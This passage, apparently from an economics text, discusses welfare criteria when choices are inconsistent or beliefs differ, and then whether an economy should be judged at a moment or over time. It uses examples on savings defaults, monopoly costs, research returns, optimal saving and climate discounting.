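| Bonus on each dollar saved | Starting rate of 0% | Starting rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25 cents | 27% | 71% |
| 50 cents | 57% | 86% |

With no bonus, the share of employees who saved differed by 47 percentage points between the two starting rates. Each employee faced only one starting rate, but the researchers assigned the rates at random, so the two groups should be alike on average. At least about 47 percent of employees, then, would save under one starting rate and not under the other.

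The company assigned the starting rate by an open lottery, so employees had little reason to take it as advice. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the mental effort of working out how much to save and a tendency to put off doing so. A defender of choice could reasonably treat avoiding effort as a preference like any other when little is at stake, but more was at stake here. About two in five employees who started at zero with the 50-cent bonus contributed nothing. Someone on the median salary of about $5,400 a year could have earned about $135 by saving the maximum for six months, and could have withdrawn their own savings at any time in an emergency.

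This was a short-term account, but defaults affect pensions too. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied a retirement plan that took 12 percent of employees' income unless they opted out. A year after being hired, 25 percent had not opted out, but the other 75 percent had, so people do not accept whatever an employer chooses for them.

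### An optimum that depends on a list

If a person's choices change with how the options are presented, the Pareto criterion has no single ranking to work with. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 5 apples and 5 loaves and trade from a printed list. Ann values each item of the good listed first at two points and each item of the other at one. Ben values every item at one point, so he is willing to swap one for one in either direction.

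If apples are listed first, Ann wants to give Ben a loaf for an apple. She gains and he is no worse off, so this is a Pareto improvement. If loaves are listed first, the opposite swap is a Pareto improvement. An economist could arrange the first swap, reverse the list, arrange the second, and record two improvements, even though Ann and Ben would end up with the same goods they had at the start.

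The optimal divisions also change. With apples first, a division is optimal only if Ann has all the apples or none of the loaves. With loaves first, it is optimal only if she has all the loaves or none of the apples. The only divisions that are optimal in both cases give everything to one person. Nobody can say which of the others are optimal without first deciding which of Ann's rankings counts, if either does.

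### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose relying on a person's choices only where those choices agree with each other. In their ranking, x is better than y for a person if that person never chooses y when x is available. They ignore features of the situation that may change what someone chooses but should not matter to an official choosing on that person's behalf, such as a default or the order of a list. The colour of a car does count, because it is the same whether the person or the official chooses the car.

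They prove that this ranking is never circular, however inconsistent the choices are. It also never contradicts a choice, since an option that a person picks from a set can't rank below another option in that set.

But the rule leaves many comparisons unresolved. Suppose nobody in the Afghan experiment would save with a starting rate of zero but not with the other rate. Then with the 50-cent bonus, about 57 percent of employees would save under either rate and about 14 percent under neither. For the remaining 29 percent, the rule does not rank saving against not saving. The rule helps even less with Ann and Ben. Any reallocation that Ann prefers under both lists must give her more items in total, which leaves Ben with fewer. Every division of the 20 items is therefore an optimum by this standard, including 5 of each.

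Bernheim and Rangel accept that people's choices can leave it unclear which option is best for them. They discuss a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when faced with thirty flavours. They think buying the jam and buying nothing could each reasonably count as the shopper's best option.

An economist can reduce the ambiguity by discarding choices people made while confused or manipulated, but must justify each exclusion. The rule also doesn't help when someone makes the same mistake every time. If Joe always buys cigarettes, the rule ranks them above whatever he gives up for them. Bernheim and Rangel defend relying on choices for their own sake, not as evidence of some deeper aim. Their rule is therefore better suited to respecting Joe's decisions than to finding out whether they are good for him.

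### Preferences without the mistakes

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned properly, and judge policies by these "laundered" or "purified" preferences. For example, if employees say they want to save but never get round to it, an economist might treat saving as their true preference and recommend a default saving rate above zero.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses between cake and fruit by picking whichever is at the front. She could know everything about both and reason without error, and still find cake more tempting when it is in front. Logic does not determine how much she should like cake. If she has no settled preference apart from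 the effect of the display, economists cannot uncover one by removing errors.

The objection is strong in cases like this, where there may be nothing to discover, but much weaker when people have their facts wrong. If a man with a nut allergy orders a cake without knowing it contains almonds, we can be confident he would have ordered something else had he known, and we don't need to imagine a perfectly rational person inside him to conclude this.

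Infante and his colleagues directed part of their criticism at Hausman, but their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach. A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, treats rationality as a standard of coherence for a person's attitudes rather than as a hidden process of perfect reasoning. This account doesn't need an inner person, but coherence alone doesn't show which preference to keep, since always choosing the cake is as consistent as always choosing the fruit.

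*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles: what is good for people should not depend on how someone presents their options, and economists should accept people's own choices as the guide. Both are easy to accept while choices are consistent. But when the customer chooses differently at different counters, an economist has to give up or limit one of them.

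### Opportunity instead of welfare

Robert Sugden gave up the search for true preferences and argued in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that economists should ask what opportunities people have, not whether they use them well. According to Collins's review, *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, he wants to replace utilitarianism as the ethical basis of economics with "contractarianism", which seeks arrangements each person could agree to for their own benefit. The customer who can buy either cake or fruit has the same opportunities whichever is at the front, so her inconsistency does not matter by Sugden's standard.

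Sugden showed that part of the case for markets holds even when people's preferences are inconsistent. In a competitive market, people can make any feasible trade that everyone involved wants at the time. Ann can get more apples or more loaves, whichever she wants at that moment. This resembles the first welfare theorem, but it does not imply that she ends up better off. If a dealer charges her a small fee for each swap and keeps reversing the list, she will slowly run out of food. Competition between dealers might keep the fee low, and Sugden would add that Ann is responsible for her own decisions, but neither reply will satisfy people who care how her life goes.

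More options can also make things worse for people who know their own weaknesses. Joe, who is trying to give up smoking, may wish his local shop did not sell cigarettes. Sugden thought such wishes were less common than behavioural economists suppose. Even if he is right, assessing people's opportunities rather than what they make of them is a value judgement. Anyone who accepts it must also decide how to compare Ann's opportunities with Ben's when she can afford far more.

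### What a planner would need to know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argued in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that even if people make mistakes, officials lack the knowledge to correct them. To set the right default for saving, officials would need to know how much people really want to save, how far their mistakes move them from that amount, and how much this varies from person to person. People also take their own precautions. Someone who knows she spends too freely may already give money to her sister for safekeeping, so a policy designed for people without such habits could make her save too much.

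In the Afghan experiment, Blumenstock and colleagues found no evidence that people in the 5 percent group saved less elsewhere, but also no sign that the average employee's total savings rose. Their survey data were too imprecise to settle either question. If researchers who ran a randomised experiment in one company could not tell, a government setting one default for millions of people will know even less.

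This is a good argument for caution, but it does not show that people's choices are right. It is also less useful when somebody has to choose a default. Roshan's employees had to start at some rate, and there is no special reason to think zero is the correct one. One alternative is to make everybody decide, as the company did at the end of the six months, when it stopped the bonuses and asked each employee whether to continue. Overall, 45 percent said yes, but the share was still 10 percentage points higher among those who had started at 5 percent. They may have learned that they could afford to save, or simply become used to it, so an economist still cannot tell which answer reflects their real preference.

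### The bet over a pillow

Perfectly consistent people can also make choices that conflict with one another. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, tell a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz put the chance at 90 percent and Wilson put it at 10 percent. They agreed to bet $100, but they could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, which would ruin it. The winner would buy a new one for $50.

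Each man therefore thought he had a 90 percent chance of gaining $50 and a 10 percent chance of losing $100, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. Both preferred to bet, so the bet was an improvement by the usual Pareto criterion. But its only effects would be to transfer $100 from one friend to the other and destroy a good pillow.

The two expectations can both be positive only because each man uses a different probability. If we apply the same probability to both, the total is always a loss of $50:

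| Chance that the filling is natural | Stiglitz's expected gain | Wilson's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $35 | −$85 | −$50 |
| 50% | −$25 | −$25 | −$50 |
| 10% | −$85 | $35 | −$50 |

Brunnermeier and colleagues turn this into a criterion. The economist considers each man's belief and every weighted average of the two. An outcome that is inefficient under all of them is "belief-neutral inefficient". Under Stiglitz's belief, for example, both men would do better if Wilson handed over $80 and they left the pillow whole. Wilson would lose $80 instead of an expected $85, and Stiglitz would gain $80 instead of an expected $35. Under Wilson's belief, the payment would go the other way. The economist can therefore conclude that the bet is wasteful without knowing what is in the pillow.

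No actual payment would have satisfied both men, however, because each expected to win. The criterion deliberately disregards people's own expectations, and its inventors call this a form of paternalism. They would use it only if the economist is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted. If the friends were betting for fun, the entertainment might be worth $50.

The criterion also leaves some cases open. Suppose that removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to society, and that Wilson had thought the pillow was probably poisonous. The bet's total would then be positive under his belief and negative under Stiglitz's, so the criterion would not settle whether the bet was efficient.

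Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a more cautious rule. As Brunnermeier and colleagues explain, it counts a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single belief would justify everyone's preference. The bet fails this test because Stiglitz can expect to gain only if the chance of a natural filling is above two-thirds, and Wilson only if it is below one-third. Calling off the bet does not count as an improvement either, since both men wanted to go ahead. The rule therefore respects their choices more than the belief-neutral criterion does, but it gives an economist no grounds for advising them to keep the pillow.

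### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin calls agreement of this kind "spurious unanimity", meaning that people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions is deciding whether to let an international organisation pay for a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and businesses to sweep away a backward way of life. The others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience without changing anything important.

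Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it. In his view, preferences alone are not reasons, and the citizens want the bridge for opposite reasons. At least one group will get an outcome it did not expect, and the group that loves the traditions may get the outcome it fears.

People often trade for opposite reasons, as a defender of markets could point out. Ann gives Ben an apple for a loaf because she would rather have the loaf and he would rather have the apple. Both can be right, because each person's taste is about their own bundle. But the two groups' predictions about the bridge contradict each other, so they cannot both be right, and the same is true of the two friends' confidence about the pillow.

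Mongin considers requiring people to agree on their beliefs as well as their values, but shows that even shared beliefs can mislead. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. The observer learns more from the reasons for their answers than from the answers.

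Austrian economists can reply to the pillow bet that they only ever claimed that people expect to gain. Stiglitz and Wilson both expected to gain, so the bet is not a counterexample to Rothbard's theorem. Pigou, who had no sympathy with Rothbard's conclusions, described what choice reveals in much the same way.

The reply saves the theorem but makes it less useful as a defence of markets. If a voluntary exchange raises social utility even when the people involved are certain to be $50 poorer in total, a rise in social utility is a weak reason to welcome the exchange. Rothbard also argued, in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, that markets tend to turn expected gains into real ones. A shopper who dislikes a jam buys another brand next week, and a business that keeps disappointing its customers loses money. This argument depends on how quickly people learn. It is less plausible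 for retirement saving than for jam, because people save for retirement only once and may not discover until they are 70 that they saved too little.

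## Should an optimum be judged at a moment or over time?

Someone who never saves may enjoy every year until retirement, then regret at 70 not having saved. An economy can have the same problem. Ann and Ben divided a fixed supply of apples and loaves, but over a longer period people can increase the supply by planting more trees or inventing a better oven. An economist therefore has to decide whether to judge an economy by how well it uses what it has today or by how well it does over many years.

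Mainstream economists can judge an economy over time, although Huerta de Soto complained that they had reduced efficiency to avoiding waste. They can treat bread today and bread next year as different goods, and then the first welfare theorem applies to both. However, the theorem assumes that people can already trade every future good, including goods that nobody has invented. In most mainstream work on the subject, economists instead ask whether an economy innovates enough or saves the right amount. Austrians use "dynamic efficiency" to mean discovery and coordination.

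### Schumpeter on waste and progress

Joseph Schumpeter made the best-known case for judging an economy over time in *Creative Destruction* (1950), part of a book he first published in 1942. He argued that an economy that makes the best use of its resources at every moment may do worse in the long run than one that never does, because the waste may be necessary for faster progress.

A patent can cause waste while it lasts and still leave people better off over time. Suppose a million households would each pay $10 a year for a new water filter, another million would pay $5, and a year's supply costs $1 to make. A company with a patent charges $10, sells to the first million and makes $9 million a year. The other households go without, although each values the filter at $4 more than it costs to make, so the economy loses $4 million of value a year. If inventing the filter cost $45 million,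 the company needs five years of these profits to recover its money (ignoring interest). Without a patent, rivals would copy the filter at once and the price would fall to $1, so nobody would pay to invent it. With a five-year patent, the waste ends after five years and everyone can then buy the filter for $1.

Schumpeter thought that many other practices that look purely restrictive, such as secrecy and long contracts, protect investment in the same way. He compared them to car brakes, which let people drive faster. He concluded that perfect competition should not be treated as the model of efficiency, because hardly anyone would introduce a new product if rivals could match it immediately.

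The filter is enough to prove that waste can be necessary for progress. Schumpeter also made the historical claim that large companies with some power over prices had become the main engine of growth. He admitted that a cartel covering the whole economy might stop all progress, and he objected only to breaking up big companies indiscriminately, not to regulation in general. In a footnote he added that his argument could change our appraisal of economic performance but not our moral judgement.

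### What monopoly costs at one time

The importance of Schumpeter's argument depends partly on the size of the waste. Arnold Harberger estimated it for American manufacturing in a 1954 paper, *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (reprinted 2009). He treated unusually high profits as a sign that an industry charged too much and produced too little.

In Harberger's illustration, an industry earns 20 percent on capital of $10 million when the average industry earns 10 percent, so it has $1 million of excess profit. If that is a tenth of its sales, its prices are about 10 percent too high. Harberger assumed that a price cut of 1 percent would lead people to buy about 1 percent more, so removing the overcharge would draw about $1 million of extra resources into the industry. The net gain would fall from about 10 cents on the first extra dollar of resources to nothing on the last, for a total of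 about $50,000. The loss from the overcharge is therefore small compared with the excess profit, but it rises with the square of the overcharge.

Harberger applied this method to 73 industries for the years 1924 to 1928. He found that the best allocation of resources would have raised consumers' welfare by less than a tenth of 1 percent of national income, or slightly more than a tenth after he corrected some of the profit figures. He attributed at most a thirteenth of 1 percent to monopoly, about $1.40 per person in early 1950s prices. He confessed he "was amazed at this result".

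Harberger's figure leaves out the $1 million that customers hand over to the industry's owners. He left the effects on distribution to his "more metaphysically inclined colleagues". Anyone who quotes his estimate as the whole harm from monopoly therefore treats moving a dollar from customers to owners as harmless.

Averages also understate the waste. Suppose two bakeries are the same size, and one charges 20 percent too much while the other charges the right prices. The average overcharge is 10 percent, but the loss is twice what it would be if both overcharged by 10 percent, because the loss rises with the square of the overcharge. *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) used data on individual companies and allowed for the effect of suppliers' overcharging on their customers' costs. It estimated that removing the gaps between prices and costs would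 raise American productivity by about 15 percent, more than a hundred times Harberger's figure. Baqaee and Farhi warn that the data are imperfect and that they had to infer which companies supply one another from figures for whole industries.

Harberger also assumed that a monopolist produces its goods as cheaply as a competitive company would. Schmitz (2012), in *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, argues that this is often false, because owners, managers and workers waste resources while competing for shares of the monopoly's profits. For example, union rules in American cement plants prevented a machine operator from holding a tool for a repairer. When foreign competition weakened the monopolies in cement and iron ore in the 1980s, these rules loosened and output per worker doubled within a few years. Schmitz estimates that such industries waste about 20 percent of the value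 they add, and his very rough estimate for the whole economy is 5 percent of national output.

The total is little more than a guess, because he assumes that other industries with strong unions wasted as much as the few he studied. But the cement plants are good evidence against Schumpeter's remark that a monopoly is generally "no cushion to sleep on", by which he meant that a company could keep its position only through alertness and energy. These industries kept their position for decades while using wasteful methods.

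None of these estimates allows for the effect of high prices on innovation, and Baqaee and Farhi deliberately held technology fixed. Suppose productivity would otherwise grow by 1.8 percent a year, and that removing the excess profits reduced this to 1.6 percent because companies did less research. A one-off gain of a tenth of 1 percent would disappear in about six months, whereas a gain of 15 percent would last about 71 years. If Harberger was right, a slight effect on growth would therefore be enough to support Schumpeter's argument, but if Baqaee and Farhi are right, the effect would have to be larger or be judged over a much longer period.

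### What research is worth

Many economists think companies do too little research because other people get much of the benefit. The private return is what the company earns on its spending, and the social return also includes everybody else's gains and losses. The social return is hard to measure because one company's research can help another by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers.

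In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these effects by classing companies as close in technology if they patented in similar fields, and close in the market if they sold similar products. A company should gain from research by others that use similar technology but serve different customers, and lose from research by competitors that use different technology. The study used changes in tax breaks to help identify cause and effect, since these altered research spending for reasons unrelated to any particular discovery. The gains from shared ideas were larger than the losses from lost customers, and the social return was at least twice the private return. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) used data to 2015 and estimated a social return of 58 percent a year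 and a private return of 14 percent.

In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) worked out how much research a country should do. They imagine a country that spends a little more on research this year and a little less next year, and ends up with the same stock of ideas. The social return is the extra consumption it gains by having some of the ideas sooner. Their 1997 working paper compared a cautious estimate of this return from earlier studies, 30 percent, with a 7 percent return on ordinary capital. In their model, the return to research is roughly inversely proportional to research spending, so the country would have to do more than four times as much research to make the two returns equal. The published version gives a range of at least two to four times.

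In 2004 William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the benefits of their innovations since the 1940s, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. Lucking and colleagues' figures imply a much larger share, a quarter of the social return. But Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on capital, and compared them with the benefits of technological progress in general, including progress that did not come from companies' own research.

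These studies make a strong case that rich countries do too little research, but they do not show that monopoly is the remedy. A government could instead pay for more research through grants, prizes or tax breaks and leave companies to compete on price.

### Why there can be too much innovation

Economic theory doesn't determine whether an economy innovates too little. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, companies do research to replace the leading product, and whoever succeeds earns a monopoly profit until somebody else invents something better. Companies can do too little research because their profit ends when the next invention arrives, while later inventors keep building on their idea. They can also do too much because part of their reward is profit the previous leader loses.

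Suppose a health service buys whichever migraine drug works best and always pays a price that gives its maker $10 million a year in profit. A new drug keeps the lead for five years, so its maker earns $50 million in total. Patients benefit from each improvement for 20 years, because later drugs incorporate it. Ignoring interest, the figures in millions of dollars are:

| New drug | Research cost | Company's profit | Benefit to patients | Outcome |
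|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 30 | 50 | 20 | Company invents it, although it costs more than it is worth |
| Much better | 60 | 50 | 80 | Company does not invent it, although it is worth the cost |

The health service would otherwise pay the same profit to the old drug's maker, so that profit is not a gain to society. Jones and Williams also note that several companies may waste money racing to the same discovery, but that a discovery can make everyone's later research easier.

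Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). The Academy credited them and the third winner, the historian Joel Mokyr, with explaining innovation-driven growth. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls the prize fully deserved but says this credit is overstated, because nobody has fully explained such growth yet. For policy, the model's main lesson is that economists need evidence to judge the balance between these forces. The evidence so far favours more research on average, but a country could need more research overall and still do too much of some kinds, such as developing slightly better migraine drugs.

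### How much to save

An economy can also save too much or too little. Imagine a village that lives on grain. If it sows s sacks of seed, it harvests 10√s sacks, keeps s of them as seed for the next year and eats the rest.

| Sacks sown | Harvest | Sacks eaten each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 24 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 36 | 60 | 24 |

The village eats most, year after year, if it sows 25 sacks. At that point, one more sack of seed would add only one sack to the harvest, just enough to replace itself. In 1961 Edmund Phelps called the corresponding policy for a whole economy the golden rule, because each generation saves as much as it would want other generations to save. In a growing economy, the rule is that the return on capital, after wear and tear, should equal the growth rate.

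A village that sows 36 sacks each year, harvests 60 and eats 24 is saving too much. If it sowed only 25 a year from its next harvest on, it could eat 35 in the first year and 25 in every later year. Everyone would gain, now and later, so the change would be a Pareto improvement. Mainstream economists call an economy dynamically inefficient if it could make such a change.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that this can happen in a competitive market without monopoly or pollution. Young people may sow too much because it is the only way to provide for their old age. They would all eat better if each generation of young people fed the old directly and expected the next generation to do the same, but no market arranges this trade because the people it would involve are not all alive at once. The proof of the first welfare theorem also fails here, because it compares the cost of a better arrangement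 with the total value of all the economy's resources. That value is infinite if the generations never end and the interest rate stays below the growth rate.

Whether a country saves too much is a question of fact. In 1989 Andrew Abel and three colleagues proposed a test, which a country passes if the owners of capital receive more from it each year than they put back in. The United States and six other rich countries passed. François Geerolf later repeated the test with better figures for land and for the income of the self-employed, and found that no advanced economy clearly passed and that Japan and South Korea had saved too much.

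A village that sows 16 sacks can move to sowing 25 only by eating less first. It must keep 25 sacks from a harvest of 40, which leaves 15 to eat that year instead of 24. In every later year it eats 25. This is not a Pareto improvement if the people who go hungry die before they recover the nine sacks they lost. Somebody has to decide how much later meals count. If the village counts each year's meals as worth 5.5 percent less than the previous year's, it should settle at about 22.5 sacks of seed. At 1.4 percent, it should settle at about 24.3.

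### What a harm in a century counts for today

Economists make such decisions with a discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar counts for each year they have to wait for it. The usual formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving, is

discount rate = pure time preference + (e × growth rate).

Pure time preference is the yearly discount applied to welfare merely because it comes later. The elasticity e is also the exponent in distributional weights, so the second part of the formula gives less weight to gains for people who will be richer than us, just as those weights do for rich people today.

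Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, and Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of the climate, chose very different numbers:

| | Stern (2006) | Nordhaus (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity e | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1,000 of harm in 100 years | $249 | $5 |

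Stern therefore recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended starting slowly. Elasticity and growth rate together explain more of the difference than pure time preference does, though many accounts concentrate on the latter. The harm would have counted as about $63 if Stern had adopted only Nordhaus's pure time preference, and about $18 if he had adopted only Nordhaus's elasticity and growth rate.

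Both men treated the growth rate as a forecast, but they defended the other numbers differently. Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person's welfare matters equally no matter when that person lives. He set pure time preference at 0.1 percent only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive to suffer the harm. Nordhaus chose pure time preference and the elasticity together so that his model matched the returns people earn on capital. He presented this as observation, and thought it wrong for an economist to replace the public's choices with a philosopher's.

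The best argument for Nordhaus's rate is that we could invest the money instead of spending it to prevent harm. If investments really return 5.5 percent, $5 set aside today will grow to more than $1,000 in a century, so spending $249 now to prevent $1,000 of harm would be an expensive way to help our descendants. This argument is sound if somebody sets the $5 aside and every generation leaves it invested until the people who suffer the harm receive it. Otherwise the compensation is only hypothetical, as it is in Kaldor's test.

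Market returns are also weak evidence of what we owe to people who aren't born yet. They reflect how people trade their own spending this year against their own spending later, and the unborn take no part in those trades. Someone who spends a bonus out of impatience isn't judging how much a great-grandchild's hunger matters. The returns are facts, but using them to measure what we owe future people is a value judgement.

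Stern's numbers also have consequences that few people accept. Dasgupta pointed out that in a simple economy with a 4 percent return on capital and no technological progress, they imply that people should save 97.5 percent of what they produce. With an elasticity of 2 instead of 1, the required saving falls by half. It is also much lower in an economy with technological progress, because later generations will be richer. But the example is still a good reason to doubt that equal concern for future people is enough to determine how much to save.

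Some conclusions do not depend on this dispute. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the benefit of a dollar of research with the formula

benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ share of income spent on research,

where g is the growth that a year's research produces and r is the discount rate. The United States grows by about 1.8 percent a year per person and spends about 2.7 percent of its income on research. At Nordhaus's rate, a dollar of research brings about $12 of benefits, and at Stern's it brings about $48. The benefits exceed the cost at any rate below 67 percent. This simple version credits research with all growth and assumes that the benefits arrive at once, and Jones and Summers find lower returns when they relax these assumptions. They still find that research is well worth its cost, so economists who disagree about the climate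 can agree about research.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

In all these models, the economist specifies what can happen and then looks for the best path. In the village example, the harvest from each amount of seed is known. In Aghion and Howitt's model, nobody knows who will make the next invention or when, but the economist specifies how likely inventions are and how much each one improves on the last. Hayek and the Austrians who followed him deny that anyone can list the possibilities beforehand, because people discover them by competing.

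An economy can therefore have one kind of dynamic efficiency without the other. A village may be inventive and still sow too much grain, or follow the golden rule exactly and never think of keeping sheep. Many Austrian economists would also reject a single discount rate for society, since they think only individuals can be impatient.

The two sides disagree less about growth than they appear to. Boettke and D'Amico argue that Kirzner's entrepreneurs both move an economy towards the most it can produce and raise that limit. Their example is Ray Kroc, who found a new way to deliver an existing product, the hamburger, through McDonald's. A mainstream economist would also call this innovation, and could try to estimate its effect on productivity.

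A mainstream economist can add that it is possible to measure the return on research without listing future inventions, just as an insurer can set premiums without knowing which houses will burn down. This is a good reply for small changes to a familiar policy, such as a slightly larger tax break for research. It is weaker for a new set of rules, because the insurer relies on fires being about as common next year as last year. Past returns give little idea of what people would invent if, for example, a country abolished patents.

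### Patents and mergers

For some policies, it makes little difference whether we judge an economy at a moment or over time. Schumpeter accepted the textbook conclusion that gravel companies produce too little if they agree to raise their prices and go on digging in the same way. The choice of standard matters more when a rule affects what people invent.

A mainstream economist asks how long a patent should last. In the filter example, it should last five years. A 20-year patent would add 15 years of waste at $4 million a year, and with a four-year patent there would be no filter. But one patent law has to cover filters, drugs and software, whose costs differ widely, and nobody can list all the inventions in advance. Austrians would also ask whom a patent stops from trying something new, and they disagree among themselves about patents.

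Evidence can help with both questions. In 2015 Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied American patents that had come before a federal appeals court, which assigns judges at random. Some judges are more willing than others to cancel a patent, so the cases resemble an experiment. After the court cancelled a patent, later inventors cited it about 50 percent more often. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs or chemicals. The study did not need a list of the inventions that patents had been blocking, so an Austrian economist could use it too. The result is a good reason to consider weaker patents for electronics, but it does not show how many of the original inventions people would have made without the hope of a patent.

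Officials who review a merger face a similar choice. If they consider only the present, they ask whether prices will rise. When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, the European Commission also considered the future. It feared that the merged company would develop fewer pesticides, so it made DuPont sell most of its pesticide research organisation. An Austrian economist might object that officials cannot foresee where the next rival will come from. For example, an official reviewing a merger of two camera film makers in 1995 could have predicted decades of high film prices, and digital cameras would have proved that prediction wrong.

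That is a good reason to be modest about forecasts, but not always a reason to allow mergers, because a merger can also prevent a discovery. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma reported in 2021 that drug companies were less likely to continue developing a drug they had bought if it would compete with one of their own. They estimated that 5 to 7 percent of the purchases they studied served to stop a future rival. Findings on whether competition generally encourages innovation are less consistent. Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues found in 2005 that British companies innovated most when competition was moderate, but Aamir Hashmi found in 2013 that more competition was associated with slightly less innovation in American data.

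Better studies could narrow these disagreements without removing the need to weigh one group against another. Suppose a merger would make insulin more expensive now but lead to a cure for diabetes in 30 years instead of 40. Researchers could estimate the price rise and perhaps the chance of a cure. But many of the patients who paid more for insulin would die before the cure arrived, and officials would still have to decide how much those patients' loss counts against the gains of people who may not have been born yet.
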